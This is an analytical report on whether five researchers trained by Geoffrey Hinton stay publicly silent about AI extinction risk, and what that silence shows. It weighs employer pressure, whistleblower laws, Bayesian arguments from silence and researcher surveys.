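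The pressure they described came more from universities than from companies. All the participants at frontier companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and were encouraged to. One said the leaders brought up the worries themselves. These participants had a low opinion of how open universities are. One company researcher said that in a university "you can't talk about this", because people fear losing funding. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises these scenarios there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

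This counts somewhat against the idea that companies silence people who would speak freely on a campus. But the participants were talking about conversations among colleagues, and a company can welcome debate internally and still dislike seeing it in the press. The remark about funding is also second-hand, since it came from someone at a company.

The sample leans towards people who already had an interest in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 took part, about one in seven. They found ten of the 25 through referrals and contacts from a training programme in AI safety. The other 157 passed up the conversation even though their names would not have been published, so fear of publicity can't easily explain every case, and many were probably just busy.

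Ghahramani and Salakhutdinov hold university posts, and Ba held one, so academic ridicule could in principle have affected them. This seems a weak explanation for how little they say, because a doctoral student looking for a first job has far more to lose than a professor with an international reputation. Several of Ba's fellow professors at Toronto signed the CAIS statement.

People may also stay quiet because they misjudge their colleagues. If most of a department is privately worried but each member thinks the others are not, nobody wants to speak first, and the silence then seems to confirm that nobody is worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The Center for AI Safety had something like this in mind with the CAIS statement. The statement's preamble, reprinted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, lists creating "common knowledge" as one of its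 aims.

Researchers in this field misread each other. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked specialists in language technology in May and June 2022 for their own opinions and for a guess at how everyone else would answer. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% agreed. In the same survey, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

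Michael and colleagues emphasise misjudgements about research methods, such as scaling and benchmarks. These make it plausible that researchers could also misjudge how frightened their colleagues are, but don't show that they do. The survey also predates ChatGPT and Hinton's warning, which both gave researchers many more chances to learn what their colleagues think.

### What a contract can forbid

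An employer can restrict what its researchers say in public. A confidentiality agreement bars employees from sharing inside information, such as test results for an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the facts are public. Many companies also want to approve interviews and check research papers before publication. No copy of the rules or contracts that applied to any of the five has turned up.

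Confidentiality alone shouldn't stop researchers from saying that AI might kill everybody, because a general opinion gives away no secrets. It is much more likely to stop them from explaining what they saw that made them think so. They might decide that stating an opinion without the evidence isn't worth the trouble.

Non-disparagement agreements became a public issue in 2024 through Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he refused to sign a lifelong agreement, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few people can afford to risk that much money, and anyone who had signed quietly would have looked to outsiders like someone with nothing to say.

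Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They described a range of dangers that ended with a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction", and complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise their concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked AI companies to:

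- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop using earned shares as leverage;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

Hinton endorsed the letter, along with Bengio and Russell. Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four all worked at OpenAI. We would expect this pattern if having a job discourages open criticism, though 13 people who chose to sign a letter about being silenced are hardly a typical sample. None of the five Hinton-trained researchers is among the named signers. They are unlikely to be among the six anonymous signers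 either, since all six listed OpenAI as a current or former employer and there is no record that any of these researchers worked there.

Even without a contract, staff may worry about what happens to colleagues who object. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most employees can't tell who is right, so the case could make other staff more careful about objecting even if OpenAI's account is true.

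### Whistleblower laws since 2025

California's SB 53 is the first American law on frontier AI safety. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) says a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

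LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* goes through the limits:

- The right to report a danger that breaks no law belongs only to employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious incidents. It is unclear how many people that includes, and contractors get nothing.
- The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
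- The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53 protects someone who reports to officials or inside the company, but not someone who gives an interview or signs an open letter. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a researcher could use SB 53 as its drafters hoped and still count as silent on the scale used here.

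If Ba did lead safety work at xAI, and had a Californian contract, he could have reported a danger without the public ever hearing of it, though nothing suggests that he did. In late January 2026, LawAI counted xAI as one of only two developers publicly known to fall under the law, which had been in force for less than six weeks when Ba announced his departure.

Whistleblower protections vary elsewhere. Most American states protect only people who report a breach of the law, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who single out New York as the exception. The state's attorney general invited AI workers to send in reports in September 2026, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The European Union has legally protected people who report breaches of its AI Act from retaliation since 2 August 2026, according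 to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has had a general whistleblower law since 1998. It covers reports of dangers to health and safety, and under strict conditions it can cover disclosures to the press.

In August 2026, the United States still had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley's bill would protect private-sector employees who report a serious danger, even if the danger breaks no law. It would not protect people who go public after other routes fail, and AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add that protection.

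So the new laws have probably done little to change what researchers say in public. They help someone who knows of a particular danger and wants to tell an official. Most of the laws would not help someone like Mnih if he were worried about extinction in general.

### Does Google DeepMind keep its staff quiet?

Hinton thinks people at the big companies worry about AI more than they say. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, a July 2025 episode of the One Decision podcast, he said that many of them are "downplaying the risks publicly", although a lot of them understand the dangers well. He made an exception of Hassabis, who he thinks understands the risks and really wants to do something about them.

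Hinton knows many of these people, so his impression deserves some weight. But he didn't name anyone who was downplaying the danger or say how he could tell. Downplaying a risk also means telling the public it is smaller than you believe, which is different from staying silent. There is no record of Mnih, Graves, Ghahramani or Ba telling the public anything about the size of the risk.

In the same interview Hinton said he left Google because he was 75 and kept forgetting things when he programmed. Only the exact date, he said, depended on a meeting where he wanted to talk about risk. Fortune and others have reported that he left to speak out, but he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave to tell the truth "a myth". His boss had invited him to stay, work on safety and say whatever he liked.

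Hinton turned the offer down because he didn't trust himself to use it. "You can't take their money and then not be influenced" by the company's interests, he said, and self-censorship would follow. If he is right, a search for bans and contracts would miss the main cause, because people adjust what they say without being told to. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes a related argument about what employees tell outside reviewers. It cites research on dishonesty in groups that share a reward, and staff with shares all gain when the company's market value rises. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of how much people at AI companies hold back, and Hinton was predicting how he would have behaved in a job he didn't take.

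Google DeepMind's staff do talk about extinction, though. Lila Ibrahim, an executive there, signed the CAIS statement in 2023 and put the odds at "not zero" in August 2026. In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Royle (2026) also quotes her as saying that businesses failed to discuss the risks properly during earlier waves of technology. She recommended treating apocalyptic films as cautionary tales.

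Shah went further and favoured slowing AI progress worldwide, if anyone could enforce it. He said many colleagues agreed, including some outside the teams that work on extinction risk. He was less sure that any single company should slow down. By his account, some colleagues had worried about extinction for years, while others had come to do interesting research and hadn't thought much about AGI until recent progress made it feel real. That had left them a little more open to arguments about risk. His interviewer added that some of Shah's colleagues thought the whole thing overblown.

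Ibrahim and Shah both have jobs that involve thinking about risk, so a company would expect them to speak about it, and neither attacked Google. Their remarks show that an employee can say AI might end humanity, and the company's chief executive has signed a statement to that effect. Nobody inside Google DeepMind seems to have called the company itself reckless under their own name, so it is unclear whether an employee could. Nanda came closest, with a letter about AI companies in general.

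Like the CAIS signatures, these remarks are evidence against the idea that Mnih and Ghahramani say little about AI risk because of an outright ban. The pressure Hinton describes could still affect them, as it could any salaried employee.

### Do people speak more after they leave?

One way to test whether employers keep researchers quiet is to check whether those who leave say more afterward. Three people discussed here have left a major AI developer since the start of 2023.

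| Person | Left | Before leaving | After leaving | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Signed letters on AI research and weapons | Sustained advocacy | His opinion of the danger; he retired |
| Graves | DeepMind, by August 2023 | Technical remarks only | No statement on risk found | New employers, outside frontier AI |
| Ba | xAI, February 2026 | No statement on risk found | No statement on risk found | No new post on record |

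Hinton's case supports the theory less than it seems to, because he changed his mind about the danger shortly before he left Google. He told One Decision that he had always thought the danger was far off and that he wished he had thought about safety sooner. He would therefore have had more to say in 2023 wherever he worked. He also no longer needed an employer. His new opinion, his retirement and his freedom from Google came within months of each other, and any of them could account for much of the change in what he said publicly.

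Graves still hasn't mentioned catastrophic risk in any source found, though he left DeepMind more than three years ago and has since published a long article about his work. This would be surprising if only DeepMind had been holding him back. But he went on to other companies, which have their own interests, and journalists have less reason to ask him about frontier AI now that he models proteins. He may also have had no opinion to hold back.

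Ba has had only ten months to speak out since leaving xAI. As a co-founder he may own shares in the company, which would give him a reason to be tactful, and his farewell post promised continued friendship with the team. It is unknown whether he signed a non-disparagement agreement. If he did, he would still not be free to criticise the company.

The test works only if the person was worried before leaving, leaving removes the restriction, and someone then gives them a reason to speak. Hinton may not have been worried for most of his time at Google. Outsiders don't know whether any of the three conditions holds for Graves or Ba. Adding up the cases, one with an increase in public comment and two with none recorded, would treat a retirement, a change of field and a possible quarrel over performance as the same event.

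A fair test would also need to include people who stayed, because public discussion of AI risk grew enormously in 2023 and almost everyone in the field had more occasion to comment afterwards. Suppose people who left went from one public remark every five years to five in the same span, while colleagues who stayed went from one to four. Most of the increase would then have nothing to do with leaving. The test would have to include people who left quietly, too. Kokotajlo and Babuschkin explained their departures in terms of safety and got press coverage for it, but a researcher who leaves for a better salary and never mentions AI risk again seldom makes the news.

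## How much does one person's silence reveal about their beliefs?

One person's silence usually reveals very little about their beliefs. If nobody has asked a researcher about extinction, their silence should barely change anyone's estimate of how worried they are. Refusing to answer a direct question could be much better evidence, but there is no record of any of the five doing so. A job building frontier AI doesn't prove that someone is unworried, because some people at the companies that build it put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

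### When silence is good evidence

To argue from silence is to infer that something is false, or that a person does not believe it, because someone who might have mentioned it did not. Such arguments are often sound. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a 2022 newspaper article, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg points out that if he hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But he also describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the news had given it little coverage.

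To infer from silence that a person is not worried about AI, we need four things to be likely if they *were* worried:

1. They would think the subject important enough to have something to say.
2. They would have had a chance to say it.
3. They would have taken that chance.
4. We would have heard about it.

All four have to hold, so their probabilities multiply, and the product can be small even when each one is fairly high. The philosopher Timothy McGrew makes this point about historical records, as Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. For a record of an event to exist today, a writer must have noticed the event and written it down, and the record must have survived. If each step has a probability of 90%, the chance of a surviving record is 73%, and its absence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each step has a probability of 67%,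 the chance of a surviving record is only 30%, and its absence raises that probability from 50% to just 59%.

The argument is weaker still when the silence is second-hand. Milstead discusses the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own writings are largely lost, so Cassels relied on a later historian, Eusebius, who never reported that Papias had mentioned them. That argument needs six steps, three for each writer. If each step has a 60% probability, the silence barely changes a starting probability of 50%.

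A search for Mnih's opinions can also fail at several steps. Suppose a researcher in his position who is worried about AI risk has a 90% chance of thinking the subject worth discussing, a 40% chance of getting an occasion to speak on the record, and a 50% chance of taking it, and that a search has a 60% chance of finding the remark. These figures are guesses, but they multiply to about 11%, so roughly nine in ten worried researchers like him would look silent.

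Goldberg's more technical work emphasizes the last step. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists his five conditions for reasoning that "I would have heard by now". There must be a source that covers the subject reliably, it must have had enough time to report and have reported nothing, and the listener must be in a position to notice a report. News coverage of Hinton's opinions meets these conditions. If he announced that AI was harmless, newspapers around the world would report it within hours, so the absence of such a story is excellent evidence that he has not said so. No newspaper follows Mnih's opinions this closely.

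### Two worked cases

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use it in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of worry after silence = odds before × P(silence if worried) / P(silence if not worried)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, silence is equally common in both groups and is not evidence either way. A ratio below 1 means that silence lowers the probability that the person is worried, and a ratio above 1 means that silence raises it.

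The two cases below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the percentages. Each starts from a 50% chance that the person is worried about AI risk. "Not worried" includes people who have no opinion.

| | Nobody asked | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers who stay silent | 90% | 40% |
| Unworried researchers who stay silent | 97% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Probability of worry before | 50% | 50% |
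| Probability of worry after | 48% | 31% |

In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers, half are worried about AI risk. If nobody asks for their views, 90 worried and 97 unworried researchers stay silent, so 90 of the 187 silent researchers (48%) are worried. If someone asks each of them directly, 40 worried and 90 unworried researchers decline to answer, so 40 of the 130 who decline (31%) are worried.

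How much silence changes the estimate depends almost entirely on the share of worried researchers who would keep quiet. If every unworried researcher stayed silent in the first case, instead of 97%, the estimated chance that a silent researcher is worried would fall only from 48% to 47%. If half of the worried ones spoke up, instead of a tenth, it would fall to 34%. So anyone who treats a researcher's silence as a sign of calm is assuming that worried researchers usually speak. The possible causes of silence, from employers' pressure to not being asked, are all reasons to doubt that assumption.

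A public controversy can make researchers more likely to speak up. In September 2026, after Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction became news, other specialists joined in. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This was an especially good time for a worried researcher to comment, but no comment from any of the five has turned up. Their silence then is slightly stronger evidence that they aren't worried than silence in an ordinary month would be. But most of the people who spoke up were specialists in AI safety, who had the most reason to.

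Silence can also be evidence of worry, because people who are annoyed by talk of extinction may be more eager to speak up than people who fear it. If 90% of worried researchers and 80% of unworried ones stayed silent, a researcher's silence would raise the probability that they are worried from 50% to 53%.

The same reversal can happen when someone asks directly. Young and colleagues argue that people often say nothing because they want others to believe something they themselves think is false, but don't want to lie. To test whether people interpret silence this way, they gave 325 British participants short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question. When the question was whether the government's tax policy had made the country richer, participants took the silence as a sign that it had not. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister, who would know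 the answer, or was speaking in parliament, where lying was illegal. The experiment didn't test whether these interpretations are right, but the reasoning is sensible.

Now suppose a journalist asks an employee of an AI company whether its systems could kill everyone. An unworried employee can say no. A worried one may decline to answer to avoid lying or embarrassing the company. If 80% of worried employees and 40% of unworried ones would decline, then declining raises the probability that the employee is worried from 50% to 67%. The 31% in the table therefore depends on the assumption that worried people want to share their fears when someone asks.

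Neither version currently applies to the five. Salakhutdinov answered when interviewers asked him. Ba did not immediately answer a request for comment, but it was about tensions in his team at xAI.

### Could silence mean agreement?

According to Klieber (2024) in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, Goldberg also holds that if someone makes a claim in a cooperative conversation and a listener says nothing, the speaker may normally presume that the listener has not rejected it. In Klieber's example, Charly tells Burcu that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows it was "Bohemian Rhapsody", and Charly can expect Burcu to say so. Applied here, the principle would reverse the argument, because former students who have heard Hinton's warning and never objected might seem to accept it.

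But Goldberg allows exceptions that cover this case. The presumption fails if there is no real conversation, if the listener is one of a huge crowd, or if objecting would be rude or have bad consequences for the listener. Hinton gives his warnings to journalists and audiences of strangers, and few people would feel obliged to correct their old supervisor in the newspapers. In the one relevant conversation on record, Salakhutdinov was not silent, since he asked Hinton why he was so worried.

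Other philosophers think the principle is too broad even with its exceptions. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, argues that it describes ideal conversations and ignores real ones, especially those involving systematically marginalised people. This objection is weaker for professors and vice presidents. Klieber makes a more general objection, that silence can express disagreement even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies, so we have to interpret each silence in context.

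She also distinguishes saying nothing at all from discussing one subject without mentioning another. Graves's article on Bayesian flow networks and Ba's farewell post both leave out AI risk, but this reveals little about their beliefs because such texts seldom mention it.

### How many AI researchers are worried?

The worked cases started from 50%, but the starting probability should come from evidence about similar people. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before the survey. The survey is now three years old, which is a long time in this field.

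Different respondents to the survey answered three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the cause was AI advances in general, with or without a 100-year limit, and 10% when it was people being unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Evidently, either the wording affected the answers or the groups happened to differ.

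Grace and colleagues also cite a more extreme example from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events for comparison.

The share of worried researchers also depends on what "worried" means. In one survey question, respondents assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes. The table uses three thresholds for the percentage they gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and applies the likelihood ratios from the two worked cases.

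| "Worried" means a chance of at least | Share of respondents | After silence, nobody asked | After declining a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 56% | 38% |
| 10% | 38% | 36% | 21% |
| 25% | 10% | 9% | 5% |

If nobody has asked the person, the choice of threshold matters far more than the silence. The table keeps the likelihood ratios fixed to show this, but someone who sees a 25% chance of extinction is probably more likely to speak up than someone who sees a 5% chance.

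AI Impacts sent the survey to 18,459 working email addresses and got a response from 15% of them. If 38% of those who answered are worried and we know nothing about the rest, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Those extremes are implausible, but a moderate difference between people who answered and people who didn't would still matter. If the people who didn't answer were half as likely to be worried, the overall share would be about 22%.

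To limit bias, AI Impacts described its survey vaguely in the invitations, so that people with strong opinions about risk would not be especially drawn to it, and offered respondents $50. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. But nobody can fully check the opinions of people who didn't respond. When Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed the 100 most-cited people in AI for a book that appeared in 2014, they warned in the invitation that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied. Müller and Bostrom (2025) reproduce the invitation in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

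Such surveys may also be a poor guide to the views of these five. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of authors at two large conferences. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and they had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers have published and how often others cite their work. Famous researchers in industry were therefore under-represented, and most of the five have spent years in that group.

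More recent surveys cover opinion since 2023 but don't provide a better starting figure. The February 2025 survey of 111 experts also asked when people should build AGI, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists four options ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". The experts' answers are about policy, and someone could choose "eventually, but not soon" out of concern for jobs.

The same problem affects a survey from autumn 2026. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted because AI has become much more capable. But the difference could also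 come from the questions, which were not the same, or from who chose to answer, since no response rate has been found for the newer survey.

A poll at a public event at Harvard University shows how large that effect can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. Other differences may explain part of the gap, since the audience was not made up of AI researchers, the wording differed slightly, and more than two years had passed. But people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also more likely to fear it.

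If "worried" means seeing at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, a starting probability of 50% that a researcher is worried is therefore defensible when we know nothing else about them, as is anything from about 20% to 60%. Unprompted silence moves the estimate by two points, which is far less than the width of that range.

### Does building AI show a lack of worry?

What people do can be better evidence than what they say. According to this argument, someone who seriously believed that their work might kill everyone would presumably stop, so those who carry on can't be very worried.

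The argument applies to only some of the five researchers' work. Mnih published DQN and Ba published Adam years before Hinton raised the alarm, when Hinton still thought the danger was far off. Graves had left frontier AI by August 2023. That leaves Mnih and Ghahramani's current work at Google DeepMind, Ba's time at xAI and Salakhutdinov's time at Meta.

Many people who build frontier AI say they are worried, including the heads of several companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as putting the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI as calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Executives may benefit from making their products sound powerful, so their employees' statements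 are stronger evidence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance of extinction and considers that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

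One reason they give for staying is that they can make AI safer. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads the field and 15% if a careless one does. Helping the careful company stay ahead then reduces the danger, even though it means helping to build the thing they fear. A related reason is that stopping alone would achieve little. *An International Agreement* describes developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, because ending the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

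There are good objections to this reasoning. Employees of every company can believe that theirs is the careful one, and each talented person who joins may speed up the race. The conclusion is also convenient for anyone who enjoys the work and the salary. But these objections are about whether worried people should build frontier AI. Some worried people clearly do build it, so a researcher's job doesn't show that they are unworried.

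This reply works best for safety specialists, whose job is to reduce the danger. It is harder to use for someone who mainly makes AI more capable, as Mnih did with DQN. Some worried people in that position do leave. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He had worked at both companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

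Staying is therefore some evidence of lower concern, but nobody has measured how strong that evidence is. Suppose a researcher is initially as likely to be worried as not. If 60% of worried researchers and 90% of unworried ones stayed in their jobs, learning that this researcher stayed would lower the probability that they are worried from 50% to 40%. If only 20% of worried researchers stayed, the probability would fall to 18%.

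Silence may add little or no evidence that a researcher who stays at an AI company is unconcerned, because the job also gives worried people a reason to keep quiet. Multiplying the likelihood ratios, 0.67 for staying and 0.93 for unprompted silence, would lower the estimate from 40% to 38%, but this treats the two facts as independent. If worried employees are silent as often as unworried ones, the ratio for silence is 1, and the estimate stays at 40%.

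## Do these five tell us anything about everyone Hinton trained?

These five were chosen because they say little in public about AI risk, so they tell us very little about how common such silence is among everyone Hinton trained. This is a selection effect. Similarly, a teacher who interviews five pupils because they failed an exam can't work out the pass rate from those five.

Hinton trained at least 51 people. These five were chosen because they say little in public about AI risk, so they can't show how common that is in the whole group. Five such people could be found whether a tenth of the group were quiet or all of it. The five are also unusually eminent, since each built an important system or helped lead a laboratory, and many of the others did neither.

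A few cases can still disprove a claim about everyone Hinton trained. Yann LeCun, a postdoc under Hinton in 1987–88 who later led AI research at Meta, publicly rejects the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, so not all of Hinton's trainees share his fear. Some have publicly supported warnings about the risk, including Ilya Sutskever and Simon Osindero, who both took doctorates under Hinton and signed the CAIS statement. Any broader conclusion would require a list of the people Hinton trained.

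### Who belongs on the list

Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists 39 people who completed doctorates under him between 1987 and 2018, although the heading above the list gives the total as 37. His older University of Toronto web list, *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students*, includes all of them except Ba.

Hinton's CV doesn't list postdocs. The University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation* credits him with more than 30 doctoral students and "many more post docs", which could mean a dozen or well over thirty. Neurotree's *Geoffrey E. Hinton*, a page in an academic family tree that users edit, lists eight postdocs: Ryan Adams, Peter Dayan, Ghahramani, LeCun, Michael Mozer, Sam Roweis, David Touretzky and Ray Watrous. Five of them also appear on *Neural Network Research Group*, an old University of Toronto web page for Hinton's group.

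Neurotree's users have not been thorough. They entered Mnih twice, as Volodymyr and as Vlad, and left out Graves. Three more names are missing too:

- Max Welling, who wrote several papers with Hinton in the early 2000s;
- Iain Murray, who describes himself as a former Toronto postdoc supported by Hinton and two colleagues;
- Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who joined Hinton's lab in July 2009, according to *Marc'Aurelio Ranzato*, a speaker profile.

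That makes 12 postdocs and 51 people in all. Roweis died in 2010, so at most 50 of them could have responded to Hinton's warning. The list of doctoral students is nearly complete, but the list of postdocs probably isn't, and it favours people who became well known.

Whether some people count as Hinton-trained depends on the definition. The CV's list of completed doctorates doesn't include James Martens, a researcher associated with the Toronto group, or Alex Krizhevsky, who worked with Hinton and Sutskever on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that won much of the field over to neural networks. Simon Kornblith signed the CAIS statement, but he worked with Hinton as a colleague at Google, not as a student or postdoc. Counting Google colleagues would add him as a signer, but it would also add everyone there who worked with Hinton and didn't sign.

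### Where they stand

The table places the 51 on the same five-level scale as before.

| Level of public stance | Who | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Sustained advocacy | LeCun, against the extinction argument | 1 |
| 4. Signature | Sutskever, Osindero | 2 |
| 3. Specific view | Salakhutdinov | 1 |
| 2. General remarks | Ghahramani | 1 |
| 1. No statement found | Mnih, Graves, Ba | 3 |
| Not searched | Everyone else | 42 |
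| Died in 2010 | Roweis | 1 |

Besides signing, Sutskever led a team at OpenAI with Jan Leike that worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. When they announced the team, they wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", according to *Experts are highly concerned*, an online introduction to AI risk. Sutskever then left to found the company Safe Superintelligence, so he is still trying to build the technology he has warned about.

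Osindero signed as a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. His signature is the only evidence of his views in this report, so it is unclear whether he thinks extinction is likely or just possible enough to deserve attention.

LeCun is as outspoken as Hinton but takes the opposite view. In May 2026 he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive" and said they were making some teenagers depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). If he is right about the teenagers, people should be careful how they talk about extinction, but the effect on teenagers doesn't change how likely extinction is.

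By September, in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he was saying that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton has also called his own figure a wild guess, but the two disagree about roughly how large the probability is.

LeCun, Sutskever and Hinton all signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI. Nobody could have predicted from their signatures which of them would later warn of extinction and which would call that warning destructive.

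The 42 people marked "not searched" include several whose views would be interesting: Yee Whye Teh, Radford Neal, Dayan, Brendan Frey, Richard Zemel, George Dahl and Welling. For these counts, their names were checked against the CAIS list, but their interviews, talks and posts were not searched. Any of them may have spoken at length about catastrophic risk.

A headline isn't enough to establish a researcher's views on AI risk, as a piece about Welling shows. World Summit AI, a conference organiser, published it in September 2025 under the headline "Will AI Save Us—or Break Us?" *Max Welling* (2025) introduces him through his hope that AI will help design materials for carbon capture and better batteries, which is the work of CuspAI, a company he co-founded. An editor may have written the headline, and it doesn't show what he thinks about extinction.

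Four of the 50 have a known public stance, counting from the third level up, and a search found none for another four. The share with a stance could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if none of the remaining 42 has one, to 92%, if all of them do. If the roster were missing 20 postdocs, the range would widen to 6% to 94%.

The four-to-four split doesn't justify narrowing this range to an estimate of one half, because neither group was chosen at random. The silent four are in the table because somebody looked for quiet people, and LeCun and Sutskever are there because they are prominent.

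The Center for AI Safety's list can't fill the gap either. An October 2024 copy includes only two of the 50. LeCun and Salakhutdinov are not on it, though both have given their opinions, so someone who checked only that list would think half of the people with a known stance had been silent.

In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and 23 others published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*, and Hinton lists it first among the journal papers in his CV. None of the 51 people on the roster co-wrote it, though several of Hinton's Toronto colleagues did. But people usually become co-authors by invitation, and the organisers may have wanted experts in law, economics and policy more than another specialist in neural networks.

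### What would be a fair comparison?

Two of Hinton's 39 doctoral graduates (5%) signed the CAIS statement. We can't tell whether that is high or low without the same figure for similar researchers who trained elsewhere, and we haven't found one. Survey results can't replace it, because a researcher who reports a 10% chance of catastrophe in an anonymous questionnaire may still not sign a public statement.

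Even with a comparison group, the numbers would be too small to show much. The count of 2 signers out of 39 has no sampling error, though the copy of the list may be missing names. But if we treat the 39 as a sample of the kind of researcher Hinton's training tends to produce, the usual 95% interval for the signing rate is about 1% to 17%.

Suppose another supervisor also had 39 graduates and six of them signed, three times as many as Hinton's two. If we assigned the eight signatures at random among the 78 graduates, a gap at least that large would still appear about 26% of the time. The result would therefore be compatible with neither supervisor having had any influence.

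The comparison group would also have to resemble Hinton's graduates in several ways.

Hinton's students would look quiet next to young engineers at a frontier AI company, partly because many of them are older and work on other things. Eighteen of the 39 finished before 2000. Sidney Fels wrote a thesis on a glove that turns hand gestures into speech, David Plaut worked on neuropsychology, and Evan Steeg looked for patterns in protein structure. The two signers finished in 2004 and 2012, so about 10% of the 21 who graduated from 2002 onwards signed.

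Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had colleagues and chief executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, so they were more likely to hear about it and less likely to think that signing would annoy anyone. Only a person's employer at the time is relevant here. Graves now works at InstaDeep, whose chief executive, Karim Beguir, also signed, but Graves is not known to have worked there when the statement came out.

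Fame affects whose views become public, because organisers are more likely to approach well-known people and journalists are more likely to report their opinions. A comparison group matched only on age would contain many people whom nobody ever asked.

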